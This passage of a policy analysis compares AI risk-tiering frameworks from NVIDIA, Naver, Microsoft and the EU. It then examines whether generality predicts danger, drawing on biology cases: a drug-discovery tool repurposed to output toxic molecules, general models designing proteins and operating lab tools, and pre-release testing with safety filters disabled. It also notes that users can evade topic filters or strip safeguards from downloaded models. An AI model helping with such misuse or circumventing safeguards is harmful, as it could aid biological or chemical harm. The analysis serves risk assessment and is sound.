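2. They use technical means to prevent anyone from using the model outside those conditions.

For example, staff could test the chatbot on questions about bank accounts and then block every other subject. The business unit's leader, who may have a commercial interest in releasing the chatbot, could then approve it without a committee.

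General-purpose models are hard to assess because people use them in so many situations. The exception exists because much of that difficulty disappears if staff have tested the model in the only situation where people can use it. It therefore depends on the restriction working. A filter that limits the chatbot to banking does not remove its other abilities, and a user may find a way around the filter. NVIDIA does not specify how often a restriction may fail before the model has to return to level 5.

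It is also hard to tell a restriction from an ordinary safeguard. In its advice on the detailed assessment, NVIDIA lists limits on the kinds of input a model can process among the measures that make hazards more predictable. A filter that blocks every subject except banking is such a limit. Assessors could disagree about whether the filter is an ordinary safeguard, which would leave the chatbot at level 5, or a restriction on use, which would move it to level 4. A clause in the licence would not qualify for the exception, which requires a technical restriction.

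NVIDIA's example also doesn't show how far a restriction can lower a model's level. A chatbot that can only answer banking questions would score 2 for financial services and arguably 2 for text generation, putting it at level 2. NVIDIA mentions only a drop from 5 to 4, so a cautious assessor would go no lower than 4.

### Whether Nemotron 3 Ultra is a frontier model

NVIDIA states in the framework that it would classify a frontier model at level 5 but was not developing any. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that can perform an open-ended range of tasks and exceeds the abilities of "the most advanced models currently in existence".

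Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model, because no model is more capable than itself, so NVIDIA presumably means a model that exceeds all others at the time of the assessment. That is still much narrower than the Seoul commitments' definition, which also includes models that only match the most advanced ones. A company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have a frontier model under NVIDIA's definition, however capable its models became.

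NVIDIA said in August 2025 that it was developing no frontier models. It developed Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large language model, between December 2025 and April 2026 and released it for download in June 2026. NVIDIA (2026) calls it a "frontier-scale general purpose reasoning and chat model" in its model card, a document that describes a model for its users, and described it as "built for frontier reasoning" in a blog post on the release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had also launched a collaboration with other AI laboratories in March 2026 to build the next generation of frontier systems.

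These descriptions do not necessarily contradict the framework. "Frontier-scale" can refer to a model's size, and Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, or weights. By NVIDIA's own measurements, it was not the most capable model even among those that anyone can download. The card compares it with six such models:

| Test | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult questions in many subjects, without tools | 26.7% | 37.7% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
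| Terminal Bench 2.1, tasks on a computer's command line | 56.4% | 67.2% (Kimi K2.6) |
| GPQA, advanced science questions, without tools | 87.0% | 91.0% (Kimi K2.6) |
| RULER, finding information in very long texts | 94.7% | 94.2% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

Nemotron 3 Ultra led on very long texts, but NVIDIA does not specify whether a frontier model must exceed the others in every area or in at least one. On most readings of the 2025 definition, though, Nemotron 3 Ultra is not a frontier model.

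The model could still be at level 5, because the table does not require it to be better than its rivals. On the model card, NVIDIA recommends it for chatbots, agents and "other AI-powered applications", which fits "undefined capabilities" well. Its autonomy rating is less certain. A downloaded file does nothing by itself, so it might get a 1. But NVIDIA optimised this model for agents that carry out long tasks, and a customer could let an agent act without approval, which is a 5.

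An assessor who relied on the definition of a frontier model could instead stop at level 4, because the framework at one point equates level 5 with frontier models, writing "MR5 (frontier models)". The table suggests level 5, and it is the better guide because staff use it to assign levels.

Restricting Nemotron 3 Ultra to a tested domain would be very difficult because people who download the model can modify it and remove its safeguards. The card advises them not to bypass the model's guardrails unless they have substantially similar ones, but NVIDIA cannot stop them. The framework acknowledges that there are fewer ways to reduce risk once a model is available for download.

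The definition also affects security. If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, NVIDIA promises that only essential staff will have access to the model's weights at first. Under the narrow definition, this promise would not cover a model that falls slightly short of the best.

The question will come up again in early 2027, when the first Nemotron 4 model is due. NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4 in December 2026 and describes it as a family of "open, frontier multimodal models". Naver is one of the partners helping to build the first model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*. NVIDIA also introduced Model Risk Bench, a set of tests businesses can use to examine a model's risks in areas such as cybersecurity and bias. Such tests show how a model behaves, which staff cannot learn from the three ratings.

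### The 64-point hazard score

In the detailed assessment, staff move from the whole model to its individual hazards, such as the risk that someone uses it to spread disinformation. They score each hazard with this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Part of the formula | Values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
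| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Duration and speed of onset make up severity, while detectability and predictability make up what NVIDIA calls observability. The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. There are 36 possible scores, and only four of them (36, 40, 48 and 64) are above 32.

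NVIDIA illustrates the method with a template for a model that could spread disinformation. The hazard's score falls from 49 to 5 after engineers add three safeguards. They block toxic prompts to make the hazard less frequent, limit the rate of requests to slow its onset, and put a hidden watermark in the model's output to make the hazard easier to detect.

No combination of the published values gives 49. Since 49 is 7 × 7, at least one part of the formula would have to supply a factor of 7, and none of them can. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. The template may contain a simple slip, or NVIDIA may have calculated the example with an earlier set of values. A fall from 48 to 5 is possible, and it fits the three safeguards:

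| | Before | After | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | High: 4 | Very low: 1 | Block toxic prompts |
| Duration | Permanent: 2 | Permanent: 2 | None |
| Speed of onset | Instantaneous: 2 | Gradual: 0.5 | Limit the rate of requests |
| Detectability | Latent fault: 2 | Hard to detect: 1 | Hidden watermark |
| Predictability | Uniform: 1 | Uniform: 1 | None |
| Score | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 | 1 × 2.5 × 2 = 5 | |

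This is a reconstruction, because NVIDIA publishes only the totals. The two scores would be the same if the hazard were intermittent and random, its onset slowed from instantaneous to rapid, and the watermark made it easily detectable. With either set of values, the filter for toxic prompts has to reduce the frequency from the highest value to the lowest. If it only reduced the frequency to "medium", the final score would be 15.

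The result therefore depends heavily on how well the filter works, but the template includes no evidence about that. Stelling and colleagues similarly criticize NVIDIA for not explaining how it arrived at the two scores or why a remaining risk of 5 would be acceptable.

A more serious problem is that severity does not include the number of people harmed. A permanent, instantaneous injury has a severity of 4 whether it happens to one person or a million. NVIDIA uses the word "localised" as a value for predictability, not for the extent of the harm.

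This can rank a minor fault above a catastrophic risk. Suppose a chatbot often freezes for a second, at random, because of a hidden fault. Its score is 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 40. If the same chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, and staff rate the frequency of this as very low, the score for that risk cannot exceed 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even if the weapon would kill millions of people. If staff decide that an epidemic has a gradual onset, the maximum falls to 1 × 2.5 × 4 = 10.

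Simkin and colleagues argue that because people perceive risk differently, comparing hazards is more useful than measuring each one exactly. Engineers can use the formula to compare faults that would affect similar numbers of people, such as two ways for a warehouse robot to fail. But NVIDIA's list of hazards for frontier models ranges from discrimination to weapons of mass destruction, and when hazards differ this much, the number of people harmed is one of the most important things to compare.

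### How SaferAI scored NVIDIA

In their assessment for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA's framework 16% overall, the same as xAI's and slightly below the median of 18% for the twelve companies. It scored 23% for governance, 14% each for identifying risks and for its measures to reduce them, and 11% for analysing and evaluating them.

NVIDIA did best on how it organises its staff. It got 75% for risk culture, the highest score of any company, because it describes training, open discussion of ethical questions and interviews with engineers. It also got 75% for its incident-handling procedures. But it got 0% for showing that its testers would try as hard as malicious users to bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

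The assessment praises NVIDIA's levels as "well-defined" and gives the company 50% for how it decides whether a product can go ahead. The sign-offs are well defined, since anyone who knows a model's level can look up who has to approve it. But the chatbot example shows that the boundaries between the levels are less clear.

NVIDIA scored only 10% for stating how much risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues suggest that it could easily set a maximum hazard score after engineers add safeguards, although they would prefer a limit on the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage. With the present formula, a maximum score could do little to prevent catastrophes. If NVIDIA set it at 20, for example, every hazard with a very low frequency would pass, however severe, because none can score more than 16.

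## Deciding whether a model is general-purpose or narrow

Naver and NVIDIA both use generality to help decide a model's tier, but neither explains how to measure it. NVIDIA's "distinct" and "undefined" capabilities are also hard to tell apart. The Seoul commitments, Microsoft's framework and the European Union's AI Act come closer to defining generality.

### Three definitions

| | How broad the model must be | How well it must perform | What assessors compare it with |
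|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "wide variety of tasks" | No standard of its own | The most advanced models, which it must match or exceed |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | One of six listed capabilities, or most of them | Far above the best existing performance in one, or above it in most | The best existing performance |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "wide range of distinct tasks" | "competently" | Nothing |

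The Seoul definition, in AGORA's copy, doesn't specify how many tasks make a "wide variety" or how well a model must do them. If an app translates badly between forty languages, one assessor could count hundreds of tasks, one for each pair of languages, while another could count one task, or none because the translations are so poor. Assessors can use test results to compare a model with the most advanced ones, but the signatories did not say whether it must match them in all capabilities or only some.

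Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) lists six "advanced general-purpose capabilities": general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. A model has "frontier capabilities" if it makes a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of these, or exceeds the best performance in most of them (at least four).

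Microsoft measured the six capabilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It used a benchmark only if the best models typically scored below 70% on it. As models improved, staff would have had to switch to harder tests, making results from different years hard to compare. Microsoft didn't specify how large a jump had to be to count as significant.

This was not quite a definition of generality, because a model far ahead of its rivals in mathematics but very poor at everything else would have had frontier capabilities. A model that equalled the best models in all six areas would not have had them, although it would meet the Seoul definition.

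Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which replaced the earlier version in February 2026, still prescribes a deeper assessment for any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" but no longer defines the phrase. Staff used to run the initial tests on models that they expected to have frontier capabilities and on any model pre-trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They now run them on models that fall under the frontier-model rules in laws such as the EU AI Act and its counterparts in California and New York.

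Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its developer sells it. Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of products. The Act sets no threshold for competence and gives no method for telling tasks apart. Because it doesn't compare a model with its rivals, a general-purpose model can be well behind the frontier. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), lawyers noted that "significant generality" remains undefined, but suspected that legislators had left it vague on purpose to allow for rapid technical change.

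### The EU's compute indicator

The European Commission, which enforces these parts of the Act, decided that nobody could write a precise list of the tasks a general-purpose model must perform. After a public consultation and advice from experts assembled by its Joint Research Centre, it chose a substitute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumptively general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

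- Its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission included language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It chose training compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. For many large language models, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The Commission worked through several examples, including these two:

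| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | More than 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |

The larger model has more than six times as many parameters but is below the threshold because its developer trained it on much less text. Yet a recital (an explanatory note at the start of the Act) suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. By that standard, there is a stronger case for counting the larger model as general than the smaller one.

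The smaller model is also close enough to the threshold that careful engineers could disagree about whether it is above it. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so the true figure for this model could be as low as 0.9 × 10²³, which is below the threshold.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, records that the Commission originally proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure tenfold because it considered several of its smaller reference models unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Universities and non-profit groups had trained them only for research. Raising the figure is a reasonable way to spare small research projects from regulation, but the reason for it is unrelated to how many tasks the models could perform.

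The Commission has kept the figure since then, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave it as 10²³ at the end of July 2026. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake, since the Commission's own page gives 18 July 2025.

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission follows them when enforcing the Act, as it explains in *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that break the rules. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects developers to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose.

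### Exceptions to the indicator

For an ordinary chatbot, the indicator is clearer than NVIDIA's scale. The Commission concludes that its first example, a text model trained on a broad range of internet writing with 10²⁴ operations, is probably general-purpose.

Under the Commission's exceptions, a model that meets the indicator is not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that does not meet it is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range. All but one of the Commission's examples of narrow models involve ten times the threshold compute. Models for chess and weather forecasting do not meet the indicator because they generate neither language nor pictures. A model that transcribes speech meets both conditions, since it produces text, but the Commission would still treat it as narrow if transcription is all it can do well.

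To apply an exception, an assessor must go back to the wording that the indicator was meant to replace. The Commission's examples show how difficult this is. It regards a model that turns written prompts into songs as narrow, even if the songs have lyrics, because making music is a narrow set of tasks. But it says that models that turn written prompts into pictures can serve a wide range of distinct tasks. A picture generator can make logos, textbook diagrams and film backgrounds, and a song generator can similarly make advertising jingles, lullabies and film scores. The Commission doesn't explain why it treats the two differently.

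Another example is a model trained to make sound effects that can also produce speech, but not well enough to stay consistent through a short conversation. The Commission would treat this model as narrow too if sound effects are all it does competently. This is probably right, but it depends on a standard for competent conversation that the Commission never states.

### What a test of generality must fix

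To replace these judgements with a test, a company would have to choose the tasks, decide how finely to divide them, set a pass mark, and decide whether a model's weak areas count against it. The following invented example shows how much depends on the pass mark alone. Two models each take a test in ten areas:

| Task area | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 70% | 45% |
| Summarising reports | 70% | 40% |
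| Translation | 65% | 30% |
| Programming | 60% | 95% |
| Mathematics | 60% | 95% |
| Chemistry | 55% | 90% |
| Biology | 55% | 85% |
| Law | 60% | 25% |
| Describing photographs | 65% | 30% |
| Planning long tasks | 60% | 85% |
| Average | 62% | 62% |
| Areas passed with a pass mark of 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Areas passed with a pass mark of 80% | 0 | 5 |

With a pass mark of 50%, Model X passes in every subject and looks general, while Model Y looks like a specialist in technical subjects. If the pass mark is raised to 80%, Model Y is the more general of the two, because Model X no longer passes in any subject. Their average scores are identical, so they can't be used to decide which model is more general.

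The company could also set the number of areas a model must pass to count as general-purpose. If it required eight, Model X would qualify with a pass mark of 50%, but neither model would qualify at 80%. If it required five, both would qualify at 50%, but only Model Y would at 80%. Raising the pass mark can remove models from the general-purpose category but never add them. A company could therefore raise the mark so that fewer models face its strictest precautions, and present this as a more rigorous test.

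How the company divides tasks into areas matters just as much. If it combined mathematics, chemistry and biology into one "science" area, Model Y would pass three areas out of eight. If it instead divided each of Model Y's five strong areas into three, for example by testing websites, databases and phone apps separately under programming, Model Y could pass 15 areas out of 20 with the same abilities. Which tasks the company chooses can matter even more, since Model Y would pass everything on a list of only technical subjects.

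A company that cares about even performance across areas could judge each model by its weakest area, which gives Model X 55% and Model Y 25%. Even performance is useful to a customer who wants one assistant for everything. A company worried about misuse has less reason to care that Model Y writes poor letters, so it would probably do better to count passes.

Microsoft made several of these choices in 2025 by listing six capabilities and requiring a model to be far ahead in one or to lead in most. The EU guidelines leave all of these choices to the assessor.

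### Measuring generality without a pass mark

In *General Intelligence Disentangled via a Generality Metric for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed measuring a system's generality by how its success rate changes as tasks get harder. A system is highly general if it succeeds at nearly every task up to a certain difficulty and fails at nearly every task beyond it, and less general if it solves some very hard tasks but fails some easy ones.

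Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty with ten tasks at each. One system solves every task in the first five levels and none after that. Another solves five tasks at every level, because it can do every task in half the subjects and none in the other half. Both solve 50 of the 100 tasks, so they are equally capable overall, but the system that solves all the easier tasks is more general.

This approach measures how capable a model is separately from how evenly its capability covers the tasks, whereas the Seoul and Microsoft definitions combine the two. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to people, other animals and AI systems and found that a very specialised system can also be very capable. In the invented example, the measure would probably rate Model X as more general than Model Y, with no need to choose between 50% and 80%.

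But assessors would still need to agree on a list of tasks. If every task were a chess puzzle, a chess program that solved all but the hardest would appear almost perfectly general. Assessors would also need a scale of difficulty that works across subjects, and it is hard to say whether translating a poem is more difficult than finding a bug in a computer program.

The measure gives a degree of generality, so a company would still have to decide how much is enough for a higher tier. The company would also have to consider capability separately, because a model that could do only the easiest task in every subject would score highly for generality. The measure is therefore better for comparing models on an agreed test than for deciding which tier a single model belongs in.

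### A general model fine-tuned for one job

Developers often fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it further on examples of one job. A drug company could make a protein tool by fine-tuning a large language model on protein sequences. One assessor might call the tool narrow because the company trained it for a single purpose, while another might call it general-purpose after finding that it can still draft a letter.

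The Commission's approach supports the assessor who asks for the letter. In all but one of its examples of narrow models, the developer trained the model for a single task, but each model counts as narrow because it can't competently do much else. An assessor would therefore have to test the protein tool on tasks unrelated to proteins, which the drug company has little reason to do.

The result also depends on who does the fine-tuning. If the original developer does it, the European Commission treats the tool as the same model, because it counts everything a developer does after the main training run starts as part of one "lifecycle". Read literally, this would make the tool general-purpose even if fine-tuning had erased all its other abilities.

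If a different company fine-tunes the model, the Commission regards that company as the provider of a general-purpose model only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the company would have to use more than 10²⁴. The Commission acknowledges that few companies currently modify models on this scale.

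A company that cannot determine or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for most general-purpose models and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for those with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models. In February 2026, Microsoft adopted the same fraction to decide when its own fine-tuning requires new tests.

The one-third rule helps lawyers work out who has to comply with the Act, but it is a poor guide to whether a fine-tuned model is general-purpose, because the amount of compute used in fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model gained new skills or lost old ones.

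### A narrow product built on a general model

A bank's complaint-sorting product may do only one job even though the model inside it can do hundreds. The Seoul definition of frontier AI includes both "models" and "systems", so one assessor could call the product narrow while another called the model general-purpose. Naver's 2026 framework avoids this conflict by giving tiers only to services, but then nobody has to record what the underlying model can do.

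EU law classifies a general-purpose model and a product built on it separately, which is better than making an assessor choose which one to assess. The model remains subject to the rules for models when a company builds it into a website or phone app, and the product must also meet any rules that apply to its own use.

The product's classification still depends on its intended purpose. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidance on which products are high-risk because companies use them in areas such as hiring or education. Under the draft, Mayer Brown explains, a product counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. This is more cautious than NVIDIA's scale, which gives a model with no intended industry the lowest rating for use.

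The draft guidance relies on the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. A provider might avoid the high-risk category by writing that nobody should use its product for hiring, even if the product would still rank job applicants when asked. NVIDIA is stricter, since it lowers a model's risk level only for technical restrictions on use.

### A narrow model given tools

Suppose a developer trains a small model only to turn written requests into short computer programs. If the developer then connects it to a web browser, an email account and a computer that can run those programs, the model can analyse sales figures, book a train and reply to customers. Its weights and the amount of compute used to train it haven't changed.

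An assessor could call the model narrow and the whole system general-purpose. Under the Seoul definition, the system could then count as frontier AI if it also matched the most advanced systems. The EU's definition of "general-purpose" applies to models, so classification under it depends on whether an assessor counts what the model can do with tools as part of its abilities. The Commission doesn't address this directly, but it advises developers who dispute that a model has systemic risk to describe the tools they expect it to use, which suggests it considers tools relevant to a model's capabilities.

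Another assessor could argue that the model was general before anyone gave it tools, because people write programs for many purposes. The Commission counts computer code as text, so a model that writes code meets the indicator if its developer used enough compute.

When Microsoft's staff test a model in depth, they connect it to whatever tools will most improve its performance on the dangerous ability they are testing for. They also repeat the initial tests at least every six months, partly to account for new tools. But these tests cover only models that are already within the scope of Microsoft's framework. The small programming model would probably fall outside it, so staff might never test what it could do with an email account.

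### Abilities found only after release

Testers can show that a model can do a task by having it do the task. Showing that it can do only a few tasks is much harder, because they would have to test it on all the others. Companies can therefore be fairly confident in a finding that a model is general-purpose, but they may have to revise a finding that it is narrow when someone thinks of a new task to try.

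A developer might test a model in ten areas, find that it passes in two, and release it as a narrow model. If users discover a month later that it is also good at eight jobs nobody had tested, a careful assessor would classify it differently, even though the model hasn't changed. The AI Act's definition refers to what a model can do, so the model was arguably general-purpose from the beginning, although its developer could not have known this from the test results.

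The Commission expects developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documents up to date for as long as a model exists, except for some models released under free and open-source licences. Developers that have classified their models as narrow don't have this duty, so they have the least reason to recheck their classifications, even though those classifications are the least certain.

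Microsoft's six-monthly tests could reveal some abilities that were missed earlier, but only in the six areas they cover. In 2025, Microsoft also promised to repeat its in-depth assessments at least every six months. Since February 2026, it has repeated them only after a "material" change in a deployed model's risk profile. Its examples of such changes include letting customers fine-tune the model, but it does not say whether discovering an ability the model had all along would count.

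A company could make a "narrow" classification more definite by publishing which tasks its staff tested and when. It could also promise to reclassify the model if anyone showed that it could pass tests in a stated number of other areas. Assessors could then agree on whether the classification still held, even if they couldn't be certain that the model had no other abilities.

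## Checking whether generality and intended use predict danger

Naver and NVIDIA have disagreed about whether general or special-purpose models are more dangerous. In 2024, Naver reserved the label "high risk" for special-purpose systems. NVIDIA reserves its highest capability rating for models with "undefined capabilities", which are about as general as a model can be. Naver has since moved closer to NVIDIA's view. Its 2026 matrix ranks broad-scope services above narrow-scope ones, except in the special domain of high-impact uses.

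The argument for ranking specialised systems as higher risk is that they concentrate hazardous abilities. A model trained only on molecules may be far better than a chatbot at proposing new molecules. In a 2024 press release, Naver therefore limited such systems to users with "specific qualifications".

The argument for ranking general models as higher risk is that nobody can test them in every situation where people will use them. Simkin and colleagues say this open-ended range of conditions is the main reason frontier models are hard to assess. Naver similarly cites the risk of "use across diverse purposes" in version 2.0 of its framework.

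These arguments are compatible, because one is about how much harm a known ability could do and the other is about how much remains unknown. A well-understood narrow tool can be more dangerous than a poorly understood general chatbot. A company that ranks both on one scale has to decide how much weight to give what it doesn't know.

The ideal way to check whether the tiers match actual danger would be to assign many models to tiers from their product plans alone, then have testers measure how much each model could help with harmful tasks. The evidence so far is less systematic and comes mostly from biology and chemistry, where researchers have demonstrated what particular models can do and rated one large group of narrow tools.

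### A drug-discovery tool that proposed toxic molecules

One well-known demonstration supports Naver's 2024 ordering. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company, to explain how drug-discovery AI could be misused. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the company's researchers took software that penalised toxicity and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including a nerve agent.

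*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of research on cancer drugs, concludes only that the researchers showed how easily someone could redirect a tool for designing medicines. They did not show that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody made or tested any of them.

Making them would also have been difficult. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* quotes an expert who thinks such tools might help an extremely motivated group, such as a state weapons programme, design toxic compounds. But the group would still need advanced chemistry, engineering and materials to produce the compounds and handle them safely, which is harder when nobody has studied their properties.

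Under the Korean version of Naver's 2024 matrix, this tool would have been in the special-purpose row, so Naver would have released it only to authorised users or withheld it. On NVIDIA's scale, it would be at level 3 for molecule discovery, the same level as a photo-retouching app. Naver's ordering is the better guide in this case.

### Ratings of 57 biological tools

One dangerous tool doesn't show that narrow models are usually dangerous. AI tools for biology are a better test, because there are many of them and experts have rated them on a common scale. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, describe them as "narrow but highly capable". RAND, a policy research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of such tools in September 2025. RAND's *Risk Index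 Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives these results for 57 state-of-the-art tools:

| Rating | Number of tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: high concern | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: needs a case-by-case follow-up | 15 | 26% |
| Neither red nor amber | 29 | 51% |

All of these are specialised biology tools, yet about half received neither warning. A company that placed all 57 in its strictest tier would restrict many tools that caused the raters little concern, while one that placed them all in a low tier would release 13 that caused the raters great concern. Assessors would have to look at what each tool can do to tell which ones are concerning.

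The share of dangerous tools is probably much smaller among narrow models in general, since most of them, such as spam filters and chess programs, don't involve biology or chemistry. An assessor can therefore infer little about a model's danger from its narrowness without also knowing its field, and even then needs more detail. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) separates tools that help design or modify biological material from those that only classify data or check its quality, which are often harmless.

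A red rating is a judgement about possible misuse and doesn't mean anyone has used the tool to cause harm. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a post about a report by the US National Academies, notes that biological models still had limited accuracy in predicting how diseases develop.

Company frameworks probably cover few biological AI tools, whichever risk tier they assign to narrow models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that only a handful of companies build the leading language models, while research groups in many countries build biological tools. The Seoul commitments also leave out narrow models.

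### General models that do specialist work

Naver's 2024 ordering makes most sense if specialised systems are much better than general ones at specialised work, which is becoming less true. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. An internal research model matched or outperformed specialised models on many of the 14 protein tasks in OpenAI's evaluation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

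OpenAI's research partner, Onava, also made proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 and tested whether they bound, or attached, to medical targets:

| What GPT-6.2 designed | Proteins that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of new small proteins for five targets | 35 of 322 | 10.9% |
| New sequences for known small proteins | 109 of 189 | 57.7% |
| Sequences for three new shapes | 14 of 107 | 13.1% |
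| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 128 of 182 | 70% |
| New versions of fragments from five antibody medicines | 179 of 272 | 66% |

GPT-6.2 did best when it started from a protein that scientists already knew would bind. When it designed new shapes, about one protein in nine bound. For those designs, one specialised model supplied the sequences (the order of each protein's chemical building blocks), and others helped choose which proteins to test.

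Comparisons with specialised models gave mixed results. In a preliminary analysis of one set of computer tests, 43.7% of designs by OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised model. But GPT-6.2's designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's on computer measurements, and the original RFdiffusion study reported higher laboratory success rates. OpenAI cautions that such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and how they define binding.

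Even so, these results support NVIDIA's concern about undefined capabilities. A chatbot's product plan might never mention proteins, even though the model could design them. General-purpose models have also become very capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general-purpose model.

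Breadth also cannot predict the difference between these two scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra can both do an open-ended range of tasks, so an assessor would probably give both NVIDIA's highest capability rating. Their breadth is a good reason to examine both models closely, but only testing can show whether one is more dangerous than the other.

OpenAI also has a specialised model for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind, which can perform only slightly better than a general model. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* reports that it scored 21.6% on a test of long analyses in genetics and biology, while the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 20.4%. GPT-Rosalind also used 31% fewer tokens.

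The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* describes a programme that gives selected developers and government partners access to GPT-Rosalind for pandemic preparedness work. Naver had this kind of restriction in mind for specialised models in 2024. But the restriction achieves little if a general model is almost as good and more people can use it. The Decoder reports that GPT-Rosalind reasons about molecules and disease better than regular GPT models, so its advantage may be larger on other tasks.

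### General models that run narrow tools

Assessors usually assign models to tiers one at a time, but a general model can also operate specialised ones. Shanehsazzadeh (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*. He gave two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, the names of 16 target proteins and about 16,000 words of instructions. In sessions of 24 to 48 hours, the models chose and ran open-source tools to design small proteins that would bind to the targets.

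Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. They got usable results for 15 targets, and the models succeeded on 14 of them. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound (27%). One of the targets had recently been used in a public design competition, where 9 of 245 entries bound (4%). For the same target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound (31%).

These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's because the targets and methods differed. The instructions contained much of what an expert designer knows, so a beginner without them might have had less success. But the models made every design decision themselves, and Shanehsazzadeh concludes that any laboratory could now run such a project because all the specialised tools are open-source.

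The Frontier Model Forum argues that combinations like this create biological risks that neither a general model nor a narrow tool poses to the same degree alone. It distinguishes two effects:

- **Lower barriers to entry.** Many biological tools are hard to use without training in both biology and computing. A general model can choose a tool, run it and explain the results, so more people can use abilities that already exist.
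- **A higher ceiling of harm.** General models and biological tools together could give experts abilities that they would not otherwise have, which makes the worst possible outcome worse.

An assessor who rates the general model and the narrow tool separately could miss both effects. NVIDIA's scale partly avoids this problem because it also rates autonomy. A model that runs other software for two days with little human involvement would score 4 or 5, whatever the assessor thought of its breadth. Neither of Naver's matrices rates autonomy.

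General models may also weaken restrictions on narrow tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with OpenAI's filters for biological risks turned off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. If a company limits a narrow tool to authorised users, other people might therefore be able to get a general model to build something similar, which makes the general model's own safeguards more important.

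### Accidental harm

Intended use is a much better guide to accidents. NVIDIA gives the example of a detection model used in a shop and in a hospital. Suppose the model misses one object in every thousand. A shop that uses it to count 5,000 items a day will miss about five, and staff can correct the stock list later. A hospital that uses it to track 5,000 surgical instruments a day will also miss about five, but a missed instrument could be left inside a patient.

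The model and its error rate are the same in both places, so the difference in risk comes entirely from how the model is used. Nobody is trying to cause harm, and people are using the model as its developer planned, so the developer can work out how much harm a mistake would do and test the model in the right conditions.

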